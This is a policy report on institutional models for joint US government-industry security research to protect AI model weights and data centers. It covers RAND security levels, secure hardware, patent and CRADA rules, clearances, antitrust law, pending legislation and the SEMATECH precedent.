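# Institutional Models for Joint Government-Industry Security Research on AI Infrastructure

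## Why protecting AI infrastructure needs research that companies and government do together

Joint government-industry security research is research that public agencies and private companies pay for, direct or carry out together to protect something both depend on. For AI, this is the infrastructure companies use to train and run their models: chips, software, buildings, and the people with access to them. The debate about such research is largely American. A few private US companies own many of the most capable models, while federal agencies hold much of the knowledge about the foreign intelligence services that would like to steal them. The US government has tried several forms of joint research in other fields, including the chip makers' consortium SEMATECH and the Department of Energy's national laboratories. People who work on AI security are now trying to work out which form would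 suit their problem.

### Weights, data centers and security levels

The most valuable thing to steal is a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organization RAND (2024), cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the weights avoids that expense and needs only the computing power to run the model and a description of its architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, which helps the defender a little because it is hard to move so much data unnoticed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of weights as of December 2025, though RAND counts one leak, arguably two, of a model that ranked among the best of its time.

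An AI data center is a site packed with accelerators, the specialized chips that train and run models. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, divides the data center's computing environment into four zones: computing, data storage, access for users and outside networks, and management of the other three. It leaves the building, power and cooling, supply chain and staff to a separate effort, though an attacker may come through any of those too. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, classes the sites that train frontier models as a distinct kind of infrastructure because the investment, weights, algorithms and training data are all in one place.

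RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* draws on interviews with 32 experts, lists 38 ways of stealing weights and grades attackers by the resources behind an operation. Each of its five security levels describes a system that should withstand one grade of attacker and lists what RAND judged to be the minimum measures.

| Level | Attackers the system should withstand | Examples of what RAND adds at this level |
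|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Access logs, multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Access to weights only through restricted software; two independent layers of defense |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
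| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete network isolation, formal verification of key hardware; eight independent layers |

The experts broadly agreed about the bottom of this table but disagreed about the top. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. SL5 is therefore an informed target, not a guarantee. It is aimed at a few very well-equipped attackers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from a cross-industry group called the SL5 Task Force, describes an operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, working for years with up to $1 billion.

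As of 2025, no company met even SL3, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI companies could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years with their own money. It estimates that SL5 would take at least five years and require active help from national security agencies.

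### What SL5 requires that nobody sells

RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that off-the-shelf products could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. That judgment has since softened. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a site that only runs finished models (inference) and never trains them. It argues that builders could start today with proven technology, such as data diodes, which let information pass in only one direction. Such a site needs fixed software, limited connectivity and restricted physical access, and the paper recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A company whose researchers change code every day could hardly do its ordinary work there.

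The gap is narrower than it was in 2024, and it now lies mostly in training, research and serving models to the general public. Thiergart and colleagues propose keeping weights in isolated enclaves with a deliberately limited outbound connection and moving larger transfers on encrypted physical media. They do not know whether a company could still train one model across several sites under that rule.

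Secure chips are harder to buy than secure networks. Confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted or isolated from the rest of the machine while a processor works on it, is already on the market. But Thiergart and colleagues point out that memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators depends on protections in the host processor. Vendors also do not commit to resisting physical attacks. New hardware security features take years to develop, and buyers cannot influence a chip's architecture once its designers have fixed it.

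### Three research tasks, and who holds what

The first example is a tamper-resistant accelerator, such as the "secure weight module" that Gekker and colleagues describe, a sealed device that stores the weights and does all the computing on them. It would have no operating system or drivers and would accept only a short list of commands. Hardware security modules already protect cryptographic keys this way, but their circuits are fairly simple. A secure weight module would have to contain the equivalent of a full graphics processor and, ideally, lose less than 10 percent of its performance. Leading firms estimate that tamper resistance against states would take 18 months to four years to develop. Even a perfect module would not stop an attacker who can query the model from training an imitation on its answers.

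Companies hold the chip designs, the manufacturing know-how and the knowledge of what a model needs to run fast. The government knows how a state laboratory would try to break into tamper-resistant hardware. It also has anti-tamper and emission-control technology, though *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (Nevo, 2025) acknowledges that the government has declined to share some of it in the past. The existing federal standard for tamper resistance, FIPS 140-3, does not explicitly cover state attackers, and a company writing a tougher standard alone would have to guess at their attacks.

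Developing verified software for storing and handling weights is probably the task where government is easiest to replace. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, for example that no permitted command can send weights out of the enclave. The proof must also cover combinations of commands, because an attacker may extract data by chaining operations that are each authorized. Companies have the code, in some cases billions of lines, and only their engineers can tell which parts need to touch the weights. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) runs programs in formal methods, and the National Security Agency (NSA) has techniques for auditing source code and compiled programs. But money and program management could come from elsewhere, and much of the work could start without classified documents.

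Building a secure prototype data center takes both companies and government. Nevo judged in 2025 that no existing facility or security plan could both make full use of frontier AI systems and defend them against the most capable states. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) reports that adding controls to a general-purpose site has limited benefit, and instead describes a special-purpose site, more like a factory, with fixed software, no networking and few people on site. AI companies and cloud providers know how to run large clusters and where the designs would make daily work impossible. Agencies can offer guarded sites with classified protections, counterintelligence support, and teams that test a site by attacking it. Gekker and colleagues find that no commercial red team, a group hired to break in and report how, can fully simulate a top state. Without a government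 team, the owner of a finished SL5 building would have no good way to learn whether it could withstand such an attacker.

Government and companies also know different things about real attacks. Government has classified intelligence on who is targeting the companies. The companies see the intrusions, and most have no duty to report them. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* reports that OpenAI did not notify the authorities of a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker had acted alone. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, raises the possibility that Chinese hackers could come to know more about unreleased American models than American national security leaders do.

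### Whether companies would do it anyway

Nevo accepts that AI companies have strong reasons to protect their property but argues that they will still spend too little, for two reasons. First, a company bears only a fraction of the harm. If a foreign state plants a backdoor in a model for use in wartime, the company's peacetime profits do not suffer. Second, a company that invests heavily in security while its rivals do not puts itself at a disadvantage. Gekker and colleagues add that each further layer of protection costs much more than the last, while the benefit spreads across society.

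As evidence, Nevo pointed to companies' public commitments as of 2025. Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that would substantially raise someone's ability to cause mass casualties, and OpenAI committed to no concrete security measures even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Commitments have changed a little since then. A year later, Gekker and colleagues cite DeepMind's framework as specifying confidential computing for the highest-risk models.

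*High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) argues that a commercial company cannot defend itself against a determined state, however good its intentions. Many people disagree, and the paper reports the view of AI companies, their lobbyists and some policymakers that firms already have every incentive to behave responsibly and need no onerous rules. This view is partly right. The weights are most of what an AI company has to sell, and customers in regulated industries increasingly want proof that nobody can see their data. Microsoft is working with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic, to build confidential computing into their services, and the security company Irregular has published a design paper on the subject with Anthropic. The companies did not need a government partner for this security research.

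Private motives will probably take companies a good part of the way, since Gekker and colleagues expect private investment to reach SL4. Beyond SL4 the commercial case weakens, because few customers want a model cut off from every outside network. The competition argument supports joint research less than it seems to, because a rule binding every company to the same level would remove the competitive disadvantage without a shared laboratory. Gekker and colleagues mention such baseline rules. But a rule cannot give chip designers classified knowledge or give companies access to the NSA's attackers. The case for joint research therefore rests mostly on the knowledge and skills each side holds, and the market-failure arguments bear more on who should pay.

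Much of the evidence comes from a small group of people. Nevo is the first author of the 2024 RAND report and a senior author of the agenda by Gekker and colleagues. Several of the agenda's other authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI companies and governments. They disclose that the partnerships they recommend could enlarge Irregular's market, and RAND had independent reviewers look for that bias. The five-year estimate has had few outside tests, though these ties don't make it wrong.

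### Nevo's division of the work

Nevo's remedy is a national sprint of two to three years, under the coordination of the National Security Council and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The aim is "optionality". Agencies and companies would get the tools for SL5 ready without obliging anyone to deploy them yet, so the work need not slow AI development. The main assignments are these:

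- DARPA would develop ways to harden and rewrite existing software, building on its program for translating old C code into the safer language Rust, and would dedicate a formal verification program to frontier AI systems.
- The NSA would pass its code-auditing techniques to AI companies and large cloud providers. With US Cyber Command and the CIA, it would also lead quarterly "live-fire" attacks on strategically important AI systems.
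- The National Science Foundation, together with DARPA, would fund hardware that withstands advanced physical attacks, and would take it at least as far as Technology Readiness Level 5, the stage at which components work together in a realistic test setting.
- The Department of Commerce would map the supply chain component by component through its Bureau of Industry and Security. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation would help to study whether an SL5 data center is feasible, and might also run testbeds for attacks on AI hardware.
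- The Department of Energy or the Department of Defense would build small pilot data centers and then, if those succeeded, full-scale ones.

The pilots would run models but not train them from scratch. They could serve government clients and, in an emergency, house a model that turned out after training to be critical to secure. The full-scale sites would cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them, and public-private partnerships would operate them, much as contractors run the national laboratories for the Department of Energy. Only vetted people needed for the operation could enter.

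Nevo regards each piece as worth doing even if the White House never sets up the central process. That is sensible, because the process would require many agencies to cooperate. The proposal has much less detail on the terms of the partnership, and leaves open who would choose the research agenda, who would own an invention that a chip company and an agency made together, and how rivals would share a building that holds all their model weights.

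### Four yardsticks

Those terms depend on the vehicle, the legal and organizational form through which the partners fund and run the research. Vehicles can be compared on four criteria: speed, secrecy, IP rights and capture. A vehicle that does well on one often does worse on another as a result.

Speed is the time from the decision to start until engineers have something they can use, judged against the schedules for developing chips and constructing buildings. The SL5 Task Force wants companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, but the estimate of at least five years points to 2031 or later. A vehicle does well on speed if researchers start within months and their requirements reach chip designers before an architecture is fixed. It does badly if the partners negotiate for two years before starting, or if a new administration or a company's poor quarterly results end the funding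 halfway through.

Agencies have to protect their sources and methods, and companies have to keep model weights and designs from each other as well as from foreign spies. A joint research body can fail by leaking these secrets or, less obviously, by being so closed that its findings never reach the engineers who build commercial accelerators, most of whom have no security clearance. A good joint body lets a few cleared people from each company learn enough about the threat to design against it, and turns the results into guidance that everyone else can follow.

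IP rights determine who owns what each partner brings, who owns what they invent together, and who may use it afterward. Under a good agreement, the partners settle all three in writing before work begins, contributors keep what they brought, and every company with model weights to protect can get the results on reasonable terms. Under a bad one, firms hold back their best designs for fear of losing them, or one member blocks the rest. For security audits, Gekker and colleagues would similarly protect proprietary information through cleared assessors and tiered disclosure, but would not let firms use it as a veto.

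Capture happens when a body meant to serve the public comes to serve its members, its operator or its political sponsor. The research agenda may drift toward the largest member's product plans, or the operator may repeatedly conclude that the problem requires more of its own services. A political sponsor can also capture the body by replacing its leaders to suit itself. For audits, Gekker and colleagues recommend rotating the assessors, separating audit from paid advice and giving government the authority to make spot checks. For partnerships, they suggest independent audits, perhaps under a joint board, so that neither side dominates. A practical test is whether the body has ever reported a finding that hurt one of its biggest members.

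## Rules on patents, secrets and competition that bind any joint body

Suppose two rival AI companies and a federal agency decide to build a security component together, such as the sealed secure weight module that Gekker and colleagues describe. One company contributes an accelerator design and the other contributes software. The agency provides money or laboratory staff, and knows how a foreign state would attack the finished device. Before work starts, the partners have to settle who will own the inventions, who may see the secret parts, and whether two competitors may work this closely. Most of the same rules would still apply if they put the work into a new corporation, which the Government Corporation Control Act stops an agency from creating without authority from Congress.

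### The default for patents

The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 governs inventions made under federal grants, contracts and cooperative agreements. Under the U.S. Code's *Disposition of rights* section, a nonprofit or small firm that invents something with federal money may choose to keep title to it. It must report the invention to the agency, and then normally has two years to decide. In return, the government gets a free, permanent license to use the invention or have a contractor use it on the government's behalf. An agency could therefore order copies of a security module invented this way from another manufacturer for its own data centers without paying royalties on those patents.

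The leading AI companies are too big to count as small firms, but a 1983 presidential memorandum and a 1987 executive order told agencies to offer large contractors much the same patent terms as small firms, as far as the law allows. The Department of Energy is the main exception. Its statutes give the government title to inventions that large companies make with the department's money, unless the department waives its claim. It often does, but a company should ask for the waiver before signing.

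The act also covers any invention that a contractor first conceives, or first builds and shows to work, under the federal agreement. If a company designed a tamper-detecting layer on paper with its own money three years ago, but makes the first working sample in the joint project, the government gets rights in it. A careful company would build that sample before the project begins.

The U.S. Code's *March-in rights* section also lets the funding agency require the owner to license the invention to another responsible applicant on reasonable terms, and grant the license itself if the owner refuses. The agency can do this if the owner is not taking effective steps to bring the invention into use, if the public has an unmet health or safety need, if federal regulations require a public use that the owner is not meeting, or if a licensee has broken a promise to manufacture in the United States.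 This could protect the other AI companies if one partner patents the best tamper-resistant design and then leaves it unused, but the protection is weak. No agency used this power during the law's first forty years, and on two of the four grounds an order to license has no effect until the owner has exhausted its appeals.

An agency can also depart from the default in the funding agreement. The U.S. Code lets it deny a contractor title to its inventions if a foreign government controls the contractor, or in exceptional circumstances where doing so would better serve the purposes of the act. An agency with intelligence duties may also deny title to protect its intelligence activities, which matters if the government partner is the NSA.

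Bayh-Dole covers only inventions. Much of what the two companies would bring to the module is source code, circuit layouts and manufacturing know-how, which they protect through copyright or trade secrecy. Under ordinary Pentagon contracts, the government's rights in this material depend mostly on who paid to develop it, and are broadest where the government paid for everything. A company that mixes its own code with federally funded code, and keeps poor records of which is which, can give the government broader rights than it intended.

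### What a CRADA changes

A cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) suits a project in which the agency contributes a laboratory. Under the U.S. Code, the government may provide staff, facilities, equipment and intellectual property but may not pay the outside partners, though they may pay the laboratory. The ban on paying partners is a small drawback for two well-funded AI companies, but a startup with a good idea for a tamper sensor would need to find funding elsewhere.

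Each company keeps title to what its own employees invent alone, and normally gives the government a free license for research and other government purposes. When laboratory employees make or help make an invention, the laboratory must ensure that a company partner can choose an exclusive license in a field of use negotiated beforehand. When a project has several partners, the laboratory must offer them rights that together equal what a single partner could have had, and the statute leaves the division to them. Two AI companies would probably want the same field, since both train and serve frontier models. The simplest bargain would give both a nonexclusive license in that field and let them split the other fields.

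Under a CRADA, the government can force a company to share an invention that a laboratory employee helped to make, but only in exceptional circumstances and on three grounds. These are close to the grounds in Bayh-Dole, but they do not include failure to bring the invention into use. A company that took an exclusive license to a laboratory's design and shelved it would therefore be less likely to be forced to share it than under an ordinary grant. An agency that wants wide adoption should write deadlines for using the invention into the agreement.

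The rules on confidentiality are more generous. A laboratory may not disclose trade secrets that it obtains from a company partner, and the statute sets no end date for that duty. The laboratory, or the agency if a contractor runs the laboratory, can also withhold commercially valuable results that the project itself produces for up to five years after the partners develop them, even from requests under the Freedom of Information Act. Since 2021 an agency has been able to extend this period to a total of 30 years if the information, such as nuclear technology, could reasonably need that long to reach the market.

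Five years is short for a security project. Developing the module could take most of that time, and the module would then stay in data centers for years. A first-year test report showing which attack succeeded against an early prototype could lose its special protection just as the product reached customers. The agency would not have to publish the report then, and classification or another exemption might still cover it. But the 30-year extension depends on how long commercialization takes, which is a poor fit for a report that is dangerous because a foreign intelligence service could read it.

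The law gives agencies 30 days to review a proposed agreement. This does not include negotiations between the laboratory and the companies, which can take far longer. If a contractor operates the laboratory, the agency must approve both the agreement and a joint work statement, which sets out the scope and assigns rights and duties.

### What an other transaction agreement changes

If the companies want federal money without the standard terms, the Defense Department can use an other transaction agreement. The U.S. Code lets the department fund basic, applied and advanced research through transactions that are not contracts, grants or cooperative agreements. Bayh-Dole covers only those three forms of funding, so its default terms do not automatically apply and the partners can negotiate who owns what. They could agree that each company keeps its own inventions, that the government gets a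 narrow license, and that every American AI developer can license the module at a fixed price. They could also agree on terms that are much worse for the public.

DARPA, the Defense Innovation Unit or another part of the Defense Department that the Secretary chooses can sign for the government. Where practicable, the government's share should not exceed the other parties' share, and the research should not duplicate existing defense programs. The department may pay in advance and may require repayments that go back into its research accounts. Proposals, business plans and technical information that a company submits in confidence are exempt from compulsory disclosure for five years after the department receives them. The five years start earlier than under a CRADA, since a company may submit a design long before the project produces anything.

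The Department of Energy can sign similar agreements. Its regulations, which FindLaw reproduces, allow information that the partners develop under certain technology investment agreements to be protected for up to five years from the date of development.

| | Grant or contract under Bayh-Dole | CRADA | Defense other transaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal money for the companies | Yes | No | Yes, with the partners matching it where practicable |
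| Title to a company's own inventions | Company, if it elects to keep title | Company | Open to negotiation |
| Government's right to use them | Free license | Free license in normal cases | Open to negotiation |
| Power to force a license | Four grounds | Three grounds, for inventions that laboratory staff helped to make | Open to negotiation |
| Special time limit on disclosure | None for research data in general | Up to 5 years for results, 30 in some cases | 5 years for material a company submits |

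For the module, a CRADA looks better if the partners mainly need a government team to attack prototypes, and an other transaction looks better if the agency has to pay a chip company to change its design. The partners can use both, but they would then need to make sure that no invention falls under both sets of terms.

### Clearances and foreign ownership

Patent terms matter little if secrecy rules prevent a joint body's engineers from sharing information. Much of what the government knows about attacks on hardware is classified, and an engineer needs both a personnel clearance and a specific need to know to see it. Only US citizens, not green-card holders, can hold a full clearance, and foreign nationals get limited access only in rare cases. AI companies and chip designers employ many people who are not citizens, so a classified project might exclude some of their best engineers from the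 start.

An agency or a cleared contractor must sponsor anyone who applies for a security clearance, and the government then investigates the applicant's finances, foreign contacts and past conduct. A 2004 law required agencies to decide 90 percent of applications within an average of 60 days. They have often missed that target by a wide margin, and in early 2025 the average first-time Top Secret case took around eight months. Some applicants can start on an interim clearance, but it does not give access to every kind of material. People who have had access to the most sensitive programs must also submit later writing on related subjects for review before they publish it, which is unattractive to researchers whose careers depend on papers.

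The company also needs a facility clearance to keep classified material on its own premises. It again needs a sponsor with a genuine government requirement, and its senior managers must obtain clearances. The 60-day target does not apply to facility clearances. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which handles most of these cases, also examines foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). A company must declare, among other things, any foreign holder of 5 percent or more of a class of its shares, foreign directors, and substantial foreign revenue.

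Rules on foreign ownership of companies that do classified work could be awkward for the leading AI companies, some of which have taken money from sovereign wealth funds in the Gulf and Asia. A foreign stake does not automatically disqualify a company. If the investor cannot appoint a director, a board resolution may be enough. If it has a seat on the board, the government may require a security control agreement, with cleared American directors overseeing the classified work. If a foreign owner controls the company, it may have to hand its voting rights to American proxies. Each arrangement takes negotiation, and a new funding round can prompt another review.

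A company can reduce the burden by putting the cleared work in a separate subsidiary. A 2010 executive order also created a program for sharing classified information with the private sector. The program can give a few employees enough access to attend briefings on government premises, which would help a chief security officer understand the threat but would not let a design team work on classified requirements every day.

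The most practical arrangement for the module may be to keep most of the design unclassified and have a small cleared group write open requirements, such as how long the casing must resist a certain kind of probing. Some information would be lost in the process. But a classified circuit could not go to an uncleared foreign factory, and factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced accelerators.

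### Secrecy orders and export controls

The government can restrict what the partners publish even if their project is unclassified. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office shows sensitive applications to defense agencies. If an agency concludes that publication would harm national security, the office must order the inventor to keep the invention secret, even if no federal money went into it. The order lasts up to a year, but the agency can renew it, and about 6,000 orders have been in force in recent years. Until the order ends, the office will not grant the patent, and the inventor may not publish the invention or apply for a patent on it abroad. Owners can ask the government for compensation. Owners who break the order can lose the patent and face up to two years in prison.

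A secrecy order would be a serious loss for everyone except the module's developers, because others could not read about the technique. The two companies could probably still use it internally with permission, so for them the order would be a nuisance. Even without an order, an inventor must wait six months after filing in the United States before filing abroad, unless the patent office grants a license sooner, which it usually does.

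Export controls affect hiring more directly. The Commerce Department's export rules cover technology for designing and making advanced accelerators, and they treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country. Showing a foreign colleague a circuit layout may therefore require a license. Sharing it with citizens and green-card holders does not, which makes these rules looser than the clearance system. An executive order gives agencies 90 days to decide a license application or refer it to the president, though time the applicant spends answering questions may not count. Information that the partners have already published is generally outside these rules, which gives them a reason to release whatever they safely can.

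If the agency brings military anti-tamper technology, the State Department's stricter arms-export regulations may also apply. The government can change export controls abruptly. According to *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, a 2026 Just Security article, the executive branch placed export controls on Anthropic's models Mythos and Fable for 18 days because of concern about their capabilities. A joint project lasting several years has to plan for rules that may change faster than its design.

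### When rivals may do research together

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade, and two competitors who design a component together have plainly made an agreement. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) explains that courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing and market allocation, as illegal per se, meaning without further inquiry. They judge most others under the rule of reason, which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. Joint research usually falls under the rule of reason. A court reviewing the module would ask whether the two companies still compete on their models, how much of the market they hold together, and whether they have agreed to restrictions that the project does not need.

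The National Cooperative Research and Production Act (NCRPA) strengthens this position by requiring courts to apply the rule of reason to qualifying joint ventures, including those for experiments, prototype testing and the exchange of research information. If the partners notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 90 days of signing a written agreement, a plaintiff who wins can normally recover only actual damages, rather than the triple damages antitrust law otherwise awards. A company that defeats a frivolous suit may also recover its legal fees.

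A filing gives no immunity, so the government can still sue and a court can still order the partners to stop. The law does not cover agreements to limit output, exchanges of price or cost information beyond what the project reasonably requires, or promises to stay out of other research. The government also publishes a notice in the Federal Register that identifies the members and describes the venture in general terms. This disclosure does little harm for most research, but a foreign intelligence service would want to know which companies are developing security for each other's model weights. The partners can keep the description broad, as long as it still covers the work they want to protect.

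*Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that the NCRPA is often no use in AI security, because researchers who discover a flaw need to call their counterparts at once and will not draw up a formal contract first. This is a good point about emergencies, but it has little force against a project to build the module, which would need a contract anyway to settle money and patents. The partners could then file an NCRPA notice with little extra work.

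### The missing guidelines

Until recently, companies could also look to guidelines on collaboration among competitors, which the Justice Department and the FTC issued in 2000. The guidelines described "safety zones" within which the agencies would not normally challenge a collaboration. The agencies withdrew the guidelines on December 11, 2024, partly because they did not address fast-changing technologies such as AI. The agencies offered no replacement. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the FTC's chairman, voted against the withdrawal.

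On February 23, 2026, the two agencies opened a joint inquiry into new guidance and asked for public comments. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked for safe harbors for work on both AI safety and AI security. It quotes a proposal by Alden Abbott, a former FTC general counsel, to deny this protection to projects that involve bare agreements on price or output, restraints unrelated to the venture's purpose, access rules that exclude outsiders without a technical or investment reason, or unnecessary exchanges of sensitive information. A module project could avoid all four if the partners ruled them out in the contract.

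One older document still stands, a 2014 joint statement assuring companies that antitrust law should not stop them from sharing legitimate cyberthreat information. But as the institute points out, it was about technical details such as IP addresses and malware signatures. It does not clearly extend to newer subjects such as data poisoning or jailbreaks, which are inputs that get past a model's safeguards.

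The agencies had not settled the matter by autumn 2026. In September, a senior US official said enforcers needed to hear more about possible collaborations on AI safety before judging them, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. In mid-November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected antitrust experts' views on whether companies need an exemption to coordinate a slower rollout of new capabilities. Most opposed an exemption but said guidance would help. Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department states whether it would challenge a specific plan, and one added that the department would have to reply promptly.

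### Does fear of antitrust law block security work?

Just Security presents the strongest evidence that antitrust concerns discourage AI companies from cooperating. Chris Meserole, head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, testified about distillation, in which a company trains its model on the answers of a rival's model. Meserole said members had been cautious even in discussing how to identify distillation, and "have not had a conversation about how to counter ..." because of antitrust concerns. Employees of AI companies say in private that their lawyers are a main reason for the lack of cooperation. Legal review is also a bigger obstacle for a startup than for Google.

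This testimony comes from companies that would benefit from looser rules, and their lawyers' caution does not prove that the law forbids the work. Neither Just Security nor Felstead cites a case in which the government sued over joint security research. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, although Felstead suggests that fear of scrutiny may have led them to use only models they had already released. Evan Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for collective safety work than the debate suggests. Just Security accepts that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation, and a clearer law would not remove those obstacles.

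Fear of antitrust liability is more reasonable in some cases than in others. An agreement to delay a model's release restricts output, which the NCRPA excludes from its protection, and a court might condemn it per se. Sharing the names of suspicious accounts is much safer, though some cases are unclear. Building a component under a written contract has the clearest legal position, because Congress passed a law to cover it. The companies could start on the module without waiting for a new exemption.

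### The Schiff-Banks bill

On July 23, 2026, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* in the U.S. Senate, with sponsors from both parties in the House. The bill is modeled on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which gave companies an antitrust exemption for sharing information about cyberthreats. That law came 20 months after the federal antitrust agencies' 2014 statement on such sharing, because an agency statement cannot stop suits by private plaintiffs or under state law.

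The bill lists six kinds of AI security risk, including theft or distillation by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran; help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberweapons; and the loss of human ability to oversee or shut down an AI system. Its definition of unauthorized access covers copying model weights. Two or more companies could exchange information about these risks, or assistance such as hardware, software, data and staff. They could also agree to delay or limit the development or release of a model if they first notify the Justice Department in writing of the risk and the restriction.

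A company that claims the protection must prove that it acted in good faith and exclusively for the security purpose, though an insubstantial part of the action may serve other purposes. Recipients of information need internal controls to limit its use for anything else. The part on exchanging information and assistance does not permit price fixing, market division, boycotts or exchanges of price or cost information. Even if the companies prove their case, the attorney general can get an injunction by showing that their action is likely to increase the overall risk.

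Two partners building the module could probably use this exemption, but it fits their work poorly in two ways. A sealed device that protects weights from China is clearly for security, but the partners may also market it to banks that want their data kept private, and a plaintiff would argue that this second purpose was more than insubstantial. The ban on sharing cost information is also a problem, because partners who split a development budget have to discuss costs. The NCRPA allows such exchanges when the project reasonably requires them, so it offers better protection for a long engineering project. The bill would do more for urgent calls between security teams.

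Congress had not passed the bill by mid-November 2026. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators had at one stage earlier in the year secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defense policy bill. By September, the politics had become harder. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just called for an exemption that would let rivals slow AI development together. Ferguson, giving a personal opinion, responded that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption at the same time, because together they could protect incumbents from new competitors (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). In October, a Law360 headline, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, attributed a similar view to the administration.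 The bill is narrower than what Amodei asked for, but its clause on joint delays makes the two easy to confuse.

The Just Security article argues that the safeguards make abuse highly unlikely, but its writers are not neutral. They drafted an earlier proposal through the Law Reform Institute, which advised the sponsors' offices on the bill and supports it.

### Project Glasswing and the fear of a cartel

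The opposing worry is that companies could use security as cover for a cartel. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release its Mythos model publicly because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic instead gave access to more than 40 companies, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their own systems first. Madhavi Singh argues in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, that the project could violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act.

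Singh's first main charge is that the members share technical data and best practices in private. The Justice Department has taken the position that an exchange of information can be illegal even if nobody fixes a price. The second is that the arrangement excludes smaller competitors. Google can use Mythos to repair its browser and CrowdStrike also has the model, but smaller browser makers and security firms don't have access. If a court saw this as a group of competitors jointly refusing to deal with outsiders, it might condemn the arrangement as illegal per se. Singh also suspects that the claimed danger of Mythos is partly marketing, recalling that OpenAI once held back its GPT-2 model and that the large-scale harm it warned of did not follow.

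The exclusion charge is weaker if Anthropic alone chose the members, since it owns Mythos and a single company can generally choose its customers. The charge is much stronger if members helped decide who else got in, and Singh notes that the criteria for admission are unclear. The comparison with GPT-2 no longer holds up well because, by Singh's own account, Mythos found thousands of vulnerabilities in a day. This shows that the danger is real, but not whether the members are using their head start only for defense.

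As a modest remedy, Singh proposes that Anthropic ask the department for a business review letter. The department could use the review to examine how long the exclusive access lasts, limit the exchange of information to security, and check that best practices do not become barriers to newcomers. Just Security objects that such reviews often take months, but Singh points out that the department issued several letters quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic for companies cooperating on medical supplies. A letter does not rule out a later lawsuit, but it makes one much less likely.

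Two companies building a secure weight module would face the same suspicion, and possibly more of it. If they patented the module and kept it for themselves, they might be the only developers able to meet a future SL5 requirement, and a rival that could not get a license would have good reason to sue. The partners can address much of this in the founding agreement by publishing their admission rules, separating the project's engineers from the people who set prices, and promising every qualified AI developer a license on the same reasonable terms. Some companies may not join because they would be giving up a competitive advantage.

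## SEMATECH, an industry consortium with matched government money

In 1987, 14 American chipmakers formed SEMATECH, short for semiconductor manufacturing technology, a nonprofit consortium with a budget of about $200 million a year, roughly half of it from the Defense Department. Each company could gain from joint research but risked giving something away to a rival, much like two AI companies thinking of building a secure weight module together. *SEMATECH Revisited* (Flamm and Wang, 2003) calls SEMATECH perhaps the most significant private research consortium formed since Congress eased the antitrust rules for joint research in 1984. A recent proposal for AI companies to do research together is modeled on SEMATECH.

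### Why competitors joined

Between 1981 and 1986, the world market share of American companies that made chips for sale fell from 57 percent to 43 percent, according to *SEMATECH Progress and Prospects* (Mayer, 1989), a report for the federal council that advised on the project. Japanese companies gained most from the decline. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, said at a symposium recorded in the National Research Council's *The U.S. Experience* (2003) that American factories got 80 to 90 percent of their wafers, the silicon discs used to make chips, to the end of the production line. He said that Japanese factories managed 98 percent and, with the same equipment, processed two to three times as many wafers in the same time.

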